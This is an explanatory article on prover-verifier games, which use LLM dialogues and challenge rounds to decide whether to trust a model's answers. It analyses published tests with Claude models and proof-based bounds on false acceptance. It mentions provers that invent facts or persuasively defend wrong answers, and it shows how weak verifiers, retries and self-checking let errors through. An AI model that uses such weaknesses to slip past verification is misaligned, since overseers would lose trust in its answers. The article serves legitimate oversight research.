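# Prover-verifier games: how mandatory challenge rounds affect the trust placed in LLM answers

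## Interactive proofs and the decision to accept a model's answer

A prover-verifier game is a procedure for deciding whether to rely on an answer. The prover gives the answer and defends it, and the verifier questions the defence and then accepts or rejects the answer. In recent work the prover is a large language model (LLM), and the verifier is a second model or a person. In a challenge round, the verifier asks one question about a specific part of the argument and the prover replies. Some versions of the game have a mandatory challenge, which means the verifier may not accept the answer until at least one challenge round has taken place.

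People need a procedure for deciding whether to accept an answer when they could not have produced it themselves and so cannot check it by redoing the work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions many-step derivations and audits of long schedules as examples. The same problem arises when a company uses a small, cheap model to check a large model's work.

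Asking a model to explain itself is a weak way to decide whether to accept its answer. The explanation need not describe how the model reached the answer, and a fluent one can do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and co-authors (2024), in which LLM explanations made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the model's inner workings alone and ask whether a user can check the content of the argument, such as whether a step follows from the last one or an entry matches the record. People can often check one line of a proof even if they could never write the proof themselves.

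### A strong prover and a weak verifier

Computer scientists had a theory of this situation decades before chatbots. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described a conversation between two machines about a mathematical claim. The prover has unlimited computing power but need not be trusted. The verifier has limited time (its running time may grow only as a polynomial, such as the square or the cube, of the length of the claim), but it can toss coins in secret. Asking questions is part of the definition. In the short first version of the paper, from 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote that the recipient of a proof "must actively ask questions" to check it efficiently.

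*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a good example. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. For example, four dots can be joined in a chain, A–B–C–D, or in a star, with a line from A to each of the others. These two graphs are not isomorphic, because the star has a dot with three lines and the chain does not.

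With four dots anyone can see this. With thousands of dots, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and nobody knows how to write down a short proof of the difference that a weak verifier could check just by reading it. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks the first graph on heads, the second on tails.
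2. It renames the dots of that graph at random and sends the scrambled copy to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph that the copy came from.
4. If the reply is wrong, the verifier rejects. If it is right, the verifier asks again, and it accepts after m right replies in a row.

If the graphs really differ, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited power names the right one every time. If the graphs are the same apart from the names, the copy could equally well have come from either. Computing power is no help then, because the copy holds no information about the coin. The prover has to guess, and each round halves its chance of survival. After 10 rounds a false claim survives with probability 1/1,024, and after 20 rounds with probability 1/1,048,576. (Goldreich and colleagues let the verifier send all m copies in one batch, which gives the same count.)

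The test works only if the coin toss is secret. A prover that knew the result could give the right reply every time, even if the two graphs were identical. More generally, as Goldreich and colleagues note, a verifier that tosses no coins can learn nothing from a conversation that it couldn't learn from a written proof. A verifier that does toss coins needs to trust only those coins, and doesn't need to know how the prover works or what its goals are.

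The example has the two properties that define an interactive proof:

- **Completeness** is a guaranteed minimum probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly. In the graph test it is 1.
- **Soundness** is a limit on the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. In the graph test the limit is 1/2 to the power m.

Textbooks usually require only that the verifier accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false claims with probability at most 1/3, because repeating the test and taking the majority verdict can make both kinds of error as rare as desired. The definition requires the prover to convince the verifier of true claims, but it does not require anyone to show that a false claim is false. A rejection therefore means only that the prover has not shown the claim to be true.

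Interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir completed the proof of this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, in 1992. The interaction is a game because each side has its own payoff. The prover may gain from having even a false claim accepted, while the verifier gains only from reaching the correct verdict.

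Much of this fails to carry over when a language model answers a chemistry question. In the graph test the verifier knows the exact chance that a false claim survives a question. Nobody knows that number for a question like "why does your third step follow?" Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, ran the conversation between off-the-shelf models, and they claim no guarantee at all for it. Their prover may invent facts or defend an error persuasively, and their verifier may miss the error or turn down a sound argument. (Zhang and colleagues do derive bounds for verifiers that make mistakes, but someone must first supply the chance that a false claim passes each check.)

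Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out a separate obstacle: the classical theorems assume a task with a complete mathematical description. Many tasks people give to AI systems depend on human judgment or on an outside source such as the web, which the theory can treat only as a black box that returns answers. IP = PSPACE does not extend to computations that consult such a box. Chen and colleagues recover guarantees for some special cases, for instance when a few wrong answers from the box would not change the final result, but there is no proof that a typical exam question belongs to one of those cases.

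### Measuring trust

Even without a guarantee, we can treat trust as the verifier's decision to accept an answer. Someone with the answer key can then count how often the verifier was right to accept and how often it was right to reject.

This is selective prediction, in which a system reports some of its answers and withholds the rest. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a system with 90% accuracy that cannot identify its wrong answers is far less useful than one that answers 60% of questions with near-certainty and abstains on the others. A stronger model or a person can then take over the questions the system didn't answer.

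In their protocol, the reported answers are those *accepted unchanged*, meaning that the verifier accepted and the prover never revised its answer along the way. They leave out answers that the prover changed under questioning, because a change suggests that the prover was unsure to begin with. Three numbers describe the result:

- **Coverage** is the share of all questions whose answers the verifier accepted unchanged.
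- **Precision** is the share of those answers that are correct. (The remainder, the share that is wrong, goes by the name of selective risk.)
- **Selection gap** is precision minus the accuracy of all the other answers, in percentage points.

Precision alone can make a verifier look better than it is. If the prover is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts answers at random will have a precision of about 95%. The gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers would show this, because it would be close to zero.

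There is a simple rule that connects these numbers to the verifier's behaviour. Suppose a share p of the prover's answers is correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Out of N answers it accepts N × p × t correct ones and N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

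odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate of true answers / acceptance rate of false answers)

The prior odds are p / (1 − p), and the rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The verifier affects the result only through the ratio t / f.

In a hypothetical example, a prover answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so the odds that an answer is right are 1.5 to 1 before verification. The first verifier accepts 45 of the 60 right answers (75%) and 5 of the 40 wrong ones (12.5%). It is therefore 6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, which raises the odds for an accepted answer to 9 to 1, a precision of 90%. The table compares this verifier with two others that judge the same 100 answers.

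| Verifier | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Ratio | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy of the rest | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 6 | 50% | 90% | 30% | +60 |
| Stricter, no more discerning | 36 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 6 | 40% | 90% | 40% | +50 |
| Misled | 18 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 0.67 | 36% | 50% | 65.6% | −15.6 |

The middle row matters most for mandatory challenges. Suppose the discerning verifier must now ask a question before it accepts an answer, and the question makes it reject a fifth of the true answers and a fifth of the false ones it would otherwise have accepted. Coverage drops, but an accepted answer deserves exactly as much trust as before. An extra question raises precision only if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In this example, the gap still shrinks from 60 to 50 points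 because more right answers are now among the rejects, so the gap does not directly measure how far to trust an accepted answer.

The misled verifier accepts 30% of the true answers and 45% of the false ones. Because the ratio of these rates is below 1, acceptance lowers the chance that an answer is right, from 60% to 50%. An answer this verifier rejects is more likely to be right than one it accepts, with a chance of about 66%.

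The rule also shows why a good result on one set of questions may not hold on harder ones. Suppose the prover is right on only 20% of the questions. Even if the discerning verifier's ratio stays at 6, its acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct from 0.25 to only 1.5, so precision is 60% instead of 90%.

Completeness sets a minimum for the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and soundness sets a maximum for the probability that it accepts a false one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true. In the graph test with 20 rounds, this factor is at least 1,048,576, so a claim that started at a thousand to one against ends at about a thousand to one in favour. For language models, the two rates are only averages that researchers measure with a particular prover on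 a particular set of questions. They don't guarantee anything about a single answer or a deceptive prover.

### The two test sets

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, who wrote *Trust but Verify* and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, made most of the direct measurements, using two sets of exam questions.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions (93 in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology), each with four options. Its makers designed it to be hard for non-experts even with web access, but it is no longer hard for the leading models. Sedoc and colleagues list scores of 94.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with extended thinking and a majority vote over eight samples, and 94.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover in their own protocol.

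GPQA Diamond is a poor test of verifiers because provers score so high on it that few wrong answers are left to catch. With the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a precision of 97.3%, but 90.7% of the remaining answers were also correct, a gap of only 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues counted only 8 questions on which the prover's first answer was wrong, and the verifier accepted 3 of those answers unchanged. With so few cases, one different verdict would have changed the acceptance rate of false answers by 12.5 points.

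Humanity's Last Exam is a broader collection of expert-level questions, from mathematics and medicine to the humanities. Sedoc and colleagues used 513 of its multiple-choice questions. Overall accuracy was 20.1% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover, 40.0% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October 2026 all three companies had announced stronger models, so none of these scores, on either question set, shows the best a model can do.

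Most answers to these harder questions are wrong, so a verifier must accept true answers at a much higher rate than false ones for its acceptance to be reliable. Sonnet 4.6 started with 96 correct answers and 417 wrong ones, odds of 0.23. To reach a precision of 90%, a verifier would have to accept true answers at about 39 times the rate of false ones. The actual verifier, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 24 of the 96 true answers unchanged (25.0%) and 134 of the 417 false ones (32.1%), a ratio of 0.78. The chance that an answer was right fell from 18.7% before the verdict to 15.2% after acceptance. Zhang and colleagues put the selection gap at −7.1 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +0.1. The harm could be due to chance, but these data give no reason to trust an answer more because Haiku accepted it.

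## What a mandatory challenge did to acceptance in tests

Sedoc and colleagues published two comparisons between a verifier that could accept an answer at once and one that had to ask a question first. Both used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. In the main text, the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right more often with the mandatory challenge (89.9%) than without it (84.2%). In the appendix, they were right slightly less often with it (91.1%) than without it (93.5%). Either difference could be due to chance, and it isn't clear that the mandatory challenge was the only thing that changed in either comparison.

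### How a dialogue runs

Sonnet picks one of the four options and writes a short argument for it, with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that can be checked separately, and a paragraph of reasoning. Haiku reads the argument but doesn't see Sonnet's private reasoning. It accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that looks weakest. If Sonnet finds a mistake, it may switch to another option in its reply. If Haiku hasn't reached a verdict after 12 turns, the dialogue ends in rejection. Sonnet defends its own best answer throughout (other tests, described later, told it to defend a wrong one).

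Sedoc and colleagues print one dialogue in full. The question is how to design a quick diagnostic kit for a retrovirus, a virus that stores its genes as RNA. Sonnet chose the option of copying the RNA into DNA, sequencing the copy and building a real-time PCR test. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. Haiku objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but kept its answer, replying that copying into DNA is the validated method in clinical work. Haiku accepted the answer, which was correct. This counts as accepted unchanged because Sonnet kept the same option, even though it weakened part of its argument.

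Under the standard instructions, Haiku doesn't have to ask anything. Sedoc and colleagues told it to accept sound, consistent reasoning, leave obviously correct claims alone, and avoid unnecessary challenges. The average dialogue took 1.7 verifier turns. (The paper labels this figure "challenge rounds", but only verifier turns fit the reported number of model calls.) A dialogue with a challenge needs at least two turns, so at least a quarter of the dialogues must have ended on the first turn, without a question from Haiku. Some of the answers accepted unchanged may therefore have faced no challenge. Zhang and colleagues prove their bounds for a protocol with a mandatory first challenge, and they point out that the verifier in these tests could accept without one.

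In the challenge-first prompt, Sedoc and colleagues told Haiku that the questions were harder than PhD qualifying exams and that it should challenge by default. It was to accept only if every sub-claim was specific and verifiable and it was highly confident that the reasoning was airtight. They also removed the advice about wasted turns. They write elsewhere in the paper that this version forces at least one challenge before any acceptance, but the printed prompt has no such rule, so the program that runs the dialogue may enforce it. The average rose to 3.0 turns per dialogue, or about two questions, which is more than the required minimum of one.

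### Two comparisons with opposite results

The table shows both pairs of runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Sedoc and colleagues give intervals only for the appendix runs. The other two intervals were calculated by applying their method to the counts.

| Run | Accepted unchanged | Precision (95% interval) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selection gap |
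|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, standard | 152 (77%) | 84.2% (77.6–89.2) | 128 of 152 | 24 of 46 | +32.0 |
| Main text, challenge-first | 129 (65%) | 89.9% (83.5–94.0) | 116 of 158 | 13 of 40 | +29.1 |
| Appendix, standard | 108 (54.5%) | 93.5% (87.2–96.8) | 101 of 147 | 7 of 51 | +42.4 |
| Appendix, at least one challenge | 101 (51.0%) | 91.1% (83.9–95.2) | 92 of 151 | 9 of 47 | +30.3 |

"Right" and "wrong" here refer to Sonnet's final answer, after any revision.

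In the main comparison, Haiku accepted 11 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones in the challenge-first run. Because it accepted far more right answers than wrong ones, that was a 46% drop in wrong answers accepted but only a 9% drop in right ones. Precision therefore rose, even though the selection gap shrank a little.

Haiku didn't judge the same set of answers in the two runs, though, because Sonnet answered every question afresh in each. Sonnet's final answer was wrong on 46 questions in the standard run and 40 in the challenge-first run, so some of the gain in precision may reflect the smaller number of wrong answers.

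The odds that an accepted answer was right rose from 5.3 in the standard run to 8.9 in the challenge-first run. By the odds rule, about a third of that rise (on a logarithmic scale) came from Sonnet's better final answers. The rest came from Haiku accepting answers more selectively. It accepted right answers at 1.6 times the rate of wrong ones in the standard run and at 2.3 times the rate in the challenge-first run. Sonnet's answers may have improved by luck, or because the questioning led it to correct itself.

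The appendix runs suggest the opposite. With at least one mandatory challenge, Haiku accepted 9 fewer right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The ratio of its acceptance rate for right answers to its rate for wrong ones fell from 5.0 to 3.2. A user would have been better off without the rule, however bad they considered a wrong answer to be.

Neither result is strong evidence. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the change in precision is +5.7 points in the main comparison (95% interval −2.1 to +13.5) and −2.4 points in the appendix (−9.7 to +4.8). Both intervals include zero, and they overlap widely. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 84% to 90% would require about 540 accepted answers for each version, or around 750 questions. GPQA Diamond has about a quarter as many questions. An analysis that compares the two verdicts on each question could work with fewer, and the code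 that Sedoc and colleagues released includes such a test, but the paper doesn't give the results.

### The two standard runs

The two standard runs are harder to reconcile than the two comparisons. Both used Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier on the same 198 questions, but Haiku accepted 152 answers in one run, 24 of them wrong, and 108 in the other, 7 of them wrong. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the difference in the share of answers accepted is almost five standard errors.

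Sedoc and colleagues do not say what changed between the runs. They call the appendix runs "clean", which suggests that something was wrong with the earlier ones, but they don't explain the word. They list as a general limitation that providers can change a hosted model or its default settings without notice. The prompts or the code may also have changed.

The paper reports two runs of a test in which Sonnet plays both roles in a single response, and the results hardly differ. Sonnet accepted 124 of its own answers in one run and 118 in the other, with 20 wrong answers each time. This is weak evidence that the change was in Haiku or the code that passes messages between the models, rather than in Sonnet itself. The public run records might settle the question.

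Whatever the cause, it changed precision by 9.3 points, more than the mandatory challenge did in either comparison. Readers can therefore find two very different figures for what looks like the same protocol. The abstract of *Trust but Verify* gives 84.2% precision at 77% coverage, while the later paper by the same three authors (Zhang and colleagues) uses the 93.5% from the appendix run.

Sedoc and colleagues also do not say which prompt they used in the appendix run with at least one challenge. If they kept the standard prompt and only blocked acceptance on the first turn, the run nearly isolates the effect of the mandatory challenge, and it showed no benefit. If they used the challenge-first prompt, the run repeats the main comparison but does not reproduce its result.

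For the standard appendix run, Zhang and colleagues split Haiku's verdicts by whether Sonnet's first answer was right. Haiku accepted 101 of the 151 right first answers unchanged (66.9%) and 7 of the 47 wrong ones (14.9%). (The run with at least one challenge happens to have the same totals, 151 and 47, for its final answers.) So Haiku failed to accept about a third of the right answers even when it could accept immediately. With only 47 wrong answers, its true acceptance rate for them could be anywhere from 7% to 28%.

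Other verifiers tend to make the opposite mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy verifiers, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers. It reports that a language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. It also describes a specialised verifier that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A mandatory challenge can help more when the verifier is lenient. If Haiku was already rejecting 85% of the wrong answers in the appendix runs, an extra question could catch few more and risked making it reject many right ones. The main runs also fit this explanation, since Haiku accepted about half of the wrong final answers there and the stricter version helped. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the two comparisons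 it rests on may both be noise.

A cleaner experiment would take little compute. It would return to the point in the standard dialogues where Haiku accepted on its first turn, and require Haiku to ask one question before its verdict. Sonnet's first answers and the prompt would stay the same, and only these dialogues could change. Someone with the answer key could then count how many right and how many wrong answers Haiku no longer accepted. A weaker version needs no new model calls, because the protocol already logs the turn on which each dialogue ended. Someone could use the logs to check whether answers accepted after a question were right more often than answers accepted without one. This comparison would be biased, since Haiku presumably asks about the answers that look doubtful. Sedoc and colleagues report neither analysis.

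No other group seems to have published a replication, or a separate test of a model that must question an answer before accepting it. The closest study that Zhang and colleagues cite is an experiment on people by Buçinca and co-authors (2021). It found that cognitive forcing, which makes people think a decision through instead of simply taking the AI's advice, reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations alone did. That is encouraging for mandatory questions from human verifiers, but the result may not carry over to small models, which fail because they lack knowledge rather than because they aren't paying attention.

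### One model in both roles

Requiring a challenge had its clearest effect when Sonnet acted as both prover and verifier. Sedoc and colleagues had it write the whole dialogue in a single response, alternating between the prover's argument and the verifier's verdict. Without this requirement, Sonnet always accepted its own answer, so the verdict was uninformative.

A later test required the verifier to challenge in the first round, so it could not accept or reject an answer until the second. Under this rule, Sonnet accepted 124 of its 198 answers unchanged (63%). Of these, 104 were right, a precision of 83.9%. It withheld the other 74, of which 52 were right.

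This is better than no signal, but the rule removed more than two right answers for every wrong one. Sonnet's overall accuracy in that run was 78.8%, so accepting everything would have given a precision of 78.8%, and the rule added 5 points. The selection gap was 13.6 points. In the second run, reported in the appendix, the gap was 18.1 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 30.7, so the signal is probably real. The rule may not account for all of it, because the published prompt also tells the verifier to be adversarial and to challenge by default, and Sedoc and colleagues don't say whether the version without the rule had those instructions.

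They attribute the small gap to a verifier that can't effectively challenge claims it wrote itself. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang) found similar evidence in mathematics, using models that write both a solution and the assertions that check it. Mistakes in the solution carried over into the checks, which passed 13.8% of wrong solutions on MATH-500. The rate ranged from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest. A mandatory question doesn't fix this, because a model that has misunderstood a problem will probably base its question on the same misunderstanding.

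Sedoc and colleagues label one row in the appendix "self-play" without defining it, but presumably Sonnet acted as prover and verifier in separate calls with separate histories. It accepted 125 answers, of which 118 were right, a precision of 94.4%. If that reading is correct, Sonnet verified its own answers at least as well as Haiku did. The single-call version would then be weaker because the model writes both parts in one response, so it has just produced the argument it is supposed to attack.

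### Whether the extra calls are worth it

In the main comparison, the challenge-first prompt raised the average number of model calls per question from about 3 to about 6. This added 500 to 600 calls over the whole test, or roughly 50 for each wrong answer that was no longer accepted. Half the calls go to Haiku, which is much cheaper than Sonnet.

To judge whether this is a good use of computing power, we can compare it with other ways of choosing which of Sonnet's answers to trust:

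| Method | Calls per question | Right answers trusted | Wrong answers trusted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, both roles (main text) | 1 | 104 | 20 | 83.9% |
| Standard dialogue (main text) | about 3 | 128 | 24 | 84.2% |
| Challenge-first dialogue (main text) | about 6 | 116 | 13 | 89.9% |
| Standard dialogue (appendix) | not given | 101 | 7 | 93.5% |
| Self-play dialogue (appendix) | not given | 118 | 7 | 94.4% |
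| Dialogue with retries (appendix) | not given | 140 | 18 | 88.6% |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 8 | 130 | 12 | 91.5% |
| Debate, 3 copies | 9 | 162 | 27 | 85.7% |
| Reflexion | about 2.5 | 152 | 32 | 82.6% |

Self-consistency is the strongest competitor. It uses no verifier or argument, but puts the same question to Sonnet eight times and accepts the answer only if all eight responses agree. It accepted more right answers than the challenge-first dialogue (130 against 116) and one fewer wrong one (12 against 13). It needed 8 calls instead of 6, all 8 to the more expensive model. Compared with the standard dialogue in the main text, it accepted about as many right answers and half as many wrong ones. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that dialogue is comparably calibrated at a fraction of the cost. Their challenge-first run roughly supports this, but the standard run in the main text does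 not.

The appendix lists a better result for self-consistency, 96.3% precision at 81.3% coverage, but it isn't comparable with the dialogues. The samples behind it come from a benchmark by Epoch AI, a research institute, where the model could reason at length before answering (extended thinking). Sedoc and colleagues mark the row to show this, but they don't mark the row below it, for a variant in which a model picks the final answer from the eight samples. That row has the same coverage and precision, so it probably uses the same samples and needs the same warning. The main table also has two marked rows for other provers.

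Memorization is another reason self-consistency might not do as well elsewhere. Alwani and Wang found that signals based on agreement seemed to work on MATH-500 but collapsed on problems published after the model's training data ended. A model that remembers an answer will repeat it consistently. GPQA Diamond had been public for years when Sonnet 4.6 came out, so part of the agreement could come from memory. Memory could help the dialogue too, since a prover that remembers the right answer can defend it more easily.

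Debate and Reflexion accepted nearly every answer. In the debate, three copies of Sonnet answered, read each other's answers and revised over two rounds. The method accepted the result if all three agreed, which they did on 189 of the 198 questions. Debate's selection gap was 52.4 points, the largest of any method run without extended thinking, but it is based on only nine withheld answers and its interval runs from 17.4 to 85.6.

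Reflexion has Sonnet criticise and redo its own answer up to five times. The original method requires a signal that an answer is wrong, so Sedoc and colleagues instead sampled a second answer and checked whether the two agreed. Reflexion classed 14 answers as untrusted, and 11 of them were right, about the same accuracy as for the answers it classed as trusted.

The number of samples explains much of the difference between Reflexion and self-consistency. Suppose Sonnet picks a particular wrong option 80% of the time. Two samples will both pick that option 64% of the time, but all eight will in only 17% of cases when eight are drawn. Agreement between two samples is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Eight samples catch many more mistakes, but they still miss the ones that Sonnet makes almost every time.

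With retries, Sonnet starts again after a rejection, with a short summary of the failed attempts. The first answer that Haiku accepts unchanged counts as trusted, and if there is none, a majority vote decides the final answer. Compared with the standard appendix run, this added 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones, a precision of only 78%. Retries work against the mandatory challenge, which is meant to catch wrong answers, by giving those answers more chances to be accepted. If a wrong answer had an independent 14.9% chance of acceptance on each attempt, six attempts would let it through 62% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that restarting the dialogue until the verifier accepts produces a cherry-picked answer, which the verdict makes look more reliable than it is.

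The best method depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a user gains 1 point for each right answer they accept, loses L points for each wrong one, and pays nothing for the calls. In the main comparison, the challenge-first prompt beats the standard one when L is above 12/11, or about 1.1. Most serious uses would meet that condition. But self-consistency beats the challenge-first prompt at every value of L, because it accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Among all the methods in the table, debate scores highest when L is between about 0 and 2.1, self-consistency between 2.1 and 2.4, and self-play above that. These thresholds would move if a handful of answers changed, and the self-play run has no published cost. The results don't support paying for a mandatory challenge when self-consistency is available at a similar price.

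### Combining dialogue with self-consistency

The reply from Sedoc and colleagues is that the two methods catch different errors, so a user could gain by combining them. They compared the challenge-first run with self-consistency question by question:

| Which method trusted its answer | Questions | Wrong answers, self-consistency | Wrong answers, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 107 | 4 | 4 |
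| Self-consistency only | 35 | 8 | 13 |
| Dialogue only | 22 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 34 | 15 | 14 |

Both methods trusted the answer on 107 questions, and 103 of those answers were right, a precision of 96.3% (interval 90.8 to 98.5). Self-consistency trusted 12 wrong answers, and Haiku did not accept the answer on 8 of those questions. Haiku accepted 13 wrong answers, and the eight samples disagreed on 9 of those questions.

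Sedoc and colleagues' explanation is that self-consistency measures whether Sonnet keeps giving the same answer, while the dialogue measures whether Sonnet can defend it. If Sonnet makes the same mistake in all eight samples, only a question about its reasoning could expose it. If Sonnet happens to argue persuasively for a wrong option, seven more samples may show that the answer was a fluke.

Haiku's rejection of 8 of the 12 wrong answers isn't enough to establish this, because it also rejected many right ones. A verifier that accepted answers at random would catch some of the errors too. The test is whether Haiku still distinguishes right from wrong among the answers that already pass the self-consistency check. Of those 142 answers, it accepted 103 of the 130 right ones (79%) and 4 of the 12 wrong ones (33%). The ratio of these rates is 2.4, about the same as the 2.3 on the full set. If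 the two methods measured the same thing, it should have dropped towards 1. The results therefore support Sedoc and colleagues on this point, but with only 12 wrong answers, the true share of wrong answers that Haiku would accept could be anywhere from 14% to 61%.

Running both methods on every question also takes more calls, about 14 per question, and Sedoc and colleagues didn't test self-consistency alone with 14 samples. Requiring all 14 samples to agree would also lower coverage and probably raise precision, but it still couldn't expose a mistake that Sonnet makes every time.

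A user can save some calls by running the methods in sequence. If the dialogue comes first, only the 129 answers that Haiku accepts need the eight samples, and the average falls to about 11 calls per question. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* treats this kind of decision more generally, with policies for when to accept or reject an answer on an easy but unreliable check and when to defer to a more demanding one. In that framework, self-consistency is an easy check, and the demanding one is a user inspecting the output.

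## How much evidence a passed challenge gives

A good answer to one question gives a verifier some reason to trust a claim. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much trust it justifies in a protocol that begins with a mandatory challenge. The verifier keeps a running total of the evidence and accepts the claim once the total reaches a level chosen in advance. The total always starts below that level, so the claim must pass at least one real check. Whether one check is enough depends on how good it is and how reliably the verifier carries it out.

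### What can go wrong in one round

The main example is a conference schedule. A language model proposes the schedule and claims that it has no conflicts, meaning that every session suits its speakers and room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. The organizer lists all these requirements, draws one at random and asks the model to show that it holds. Suppose the organizer draws the requirement that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap. The model has to cite both schedule entries, and the organizer compares them with the official records. If the panel starts at 10:15 but the keynote doesn't end until 10:30, the check fails whatever argument the model gives.

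Three numbers describe a round like this:

- **q** is the false-pass bound, the highest probability with which a false claim passes the check if the verifier carries it out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99.
- **c** is the lowest probability that the verifier carries out the check correctly. An organizer might misread a time, for example.
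- **a** is the lowest probability that an honest prover answers adequately, with a true and checkable reply that is complete enough to pass. A model might cite the wrong record for a session that has no conflict.

A verifier's mistakes make each pass worth less. A false claim is sure to fail if the check is one that exposes the error and the verifier carries it out correctly. Both happen together with probability at least c × (1 − q). In all other cases we assume the worst, which is that the claim passes. The highest probability that a false claim passes the check, with the verifier's mistakes included, is therefore

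q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, then q̄ is 0.55. The number a doesn't appear in the formula because a prover defending a false claim may be dishonest, and the limit has to hold for any answer it gives.

### The evidence value

The evidence value starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the user's maximum tolerated probability of accepting a false claim. If δ is 0.05, the value must reach 20.

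If q̄ is 0.5, each pass doubles the value, which starts at 1. The value is 16 after four passes and 32 after five, so the verifier needs five passes to reach 20. With a weaker check, for which q̄ is 0.9, the verifier would need 29.

One pass is enough only if q̄ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, c × (1 − q) must be at least 0.95. If a check exposes 95% of false claims but the verifier makes a mistake 5% of the time, q̄ is 0.0975, so the verifier would need a second pass.

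A question that only asks for clarification, such as "What do you mean by that term?", has no known chance of exposing a false claim, so q̄ is 1 and the value does not change. The answer may help the verifier choose a better question later, but the exchange still uses up one of the available rounds.

The mandatory first challenge therefore does little by itself. Even without it, the verifier could not accept an answer at an evidence value of 1. A first challenge that only asks for clarification satisfies the rule without giving the verifier any more evidence.

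The models in the GPQA Diamond tests didn't track an evidence value. With the challenge-first prompt, Haiku asked an average of about two questions per dialogue. Two passes would meet a δ of 0.05 only if q̄ was at most 0.22 for each question, and nobody has shown that this bound holds for the chemistry questions that one model asks another.

By the odds rule, the probability that an accepted claim is true depends on both the evidence value and the share of claims that were true to begin with. If true claims are rare enough, most accepted claims will still be false.

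### The limit on false acceptance

Zhang and colleagues prove that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and adapts each answer to everything that came before.

The proof is similar to the argument that no betting strategy can beat a fair game. Suppose the claim is false, q̄ is 0.5, and the evidence value has reached 8. The next check passes with probability at most one half, which takes the value to 16. Otherwise the value falls to 0. The average outcome is therefore at most 8. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the average value at the end of the review can't be higher than the starting value of 1. Now let p be the probability that the value ever reaches 20, at which point the review stops. The average final value is then at least 20 × p. Since it can't exceed 1, p is at most 1/20. (Statisticians call a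 quantity that behaves like this a test supermartingale, and the last step is a case of Ville's inequality.)

The limit covers the whole review, so the verifier can decide as it goes when to stop, provided it accepts only at the threshold. Many ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee if someone checks the results along the way and stops when they look good.

The proof doesn't need independent rounds, only that q̄ holds in every round, given everything that has already happened. That is hard to guarantee when the verifier relies on its own judgment. Suppose a model asks one question about each of 100 false claims and wrongly passes 15 of them. Those 15 may be exactly the claims whose errors the model doesn't know enough to see. It would then pass all 15 again, and the rate of false acceptance would stay at 15% however many questions it asked, instead of falling to about 2% (0.15 ×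 0.15) after the second. The organizer avoids this problem by drawing a new requirement at random each time, so a first draw that misses the conflict doesn't make the second any less likely to hit it.

### The minimum for true acceptance

The second theorem applies when the claim is true and the prover is honest. If the verifier needs K passes and the round budget (the largest number of challenge rounds allowed) is at least K, the verifier accepts the claim with probability at least (a × c)^K. If a and c change from round to round, the bound is the product of their values over the K rounds.

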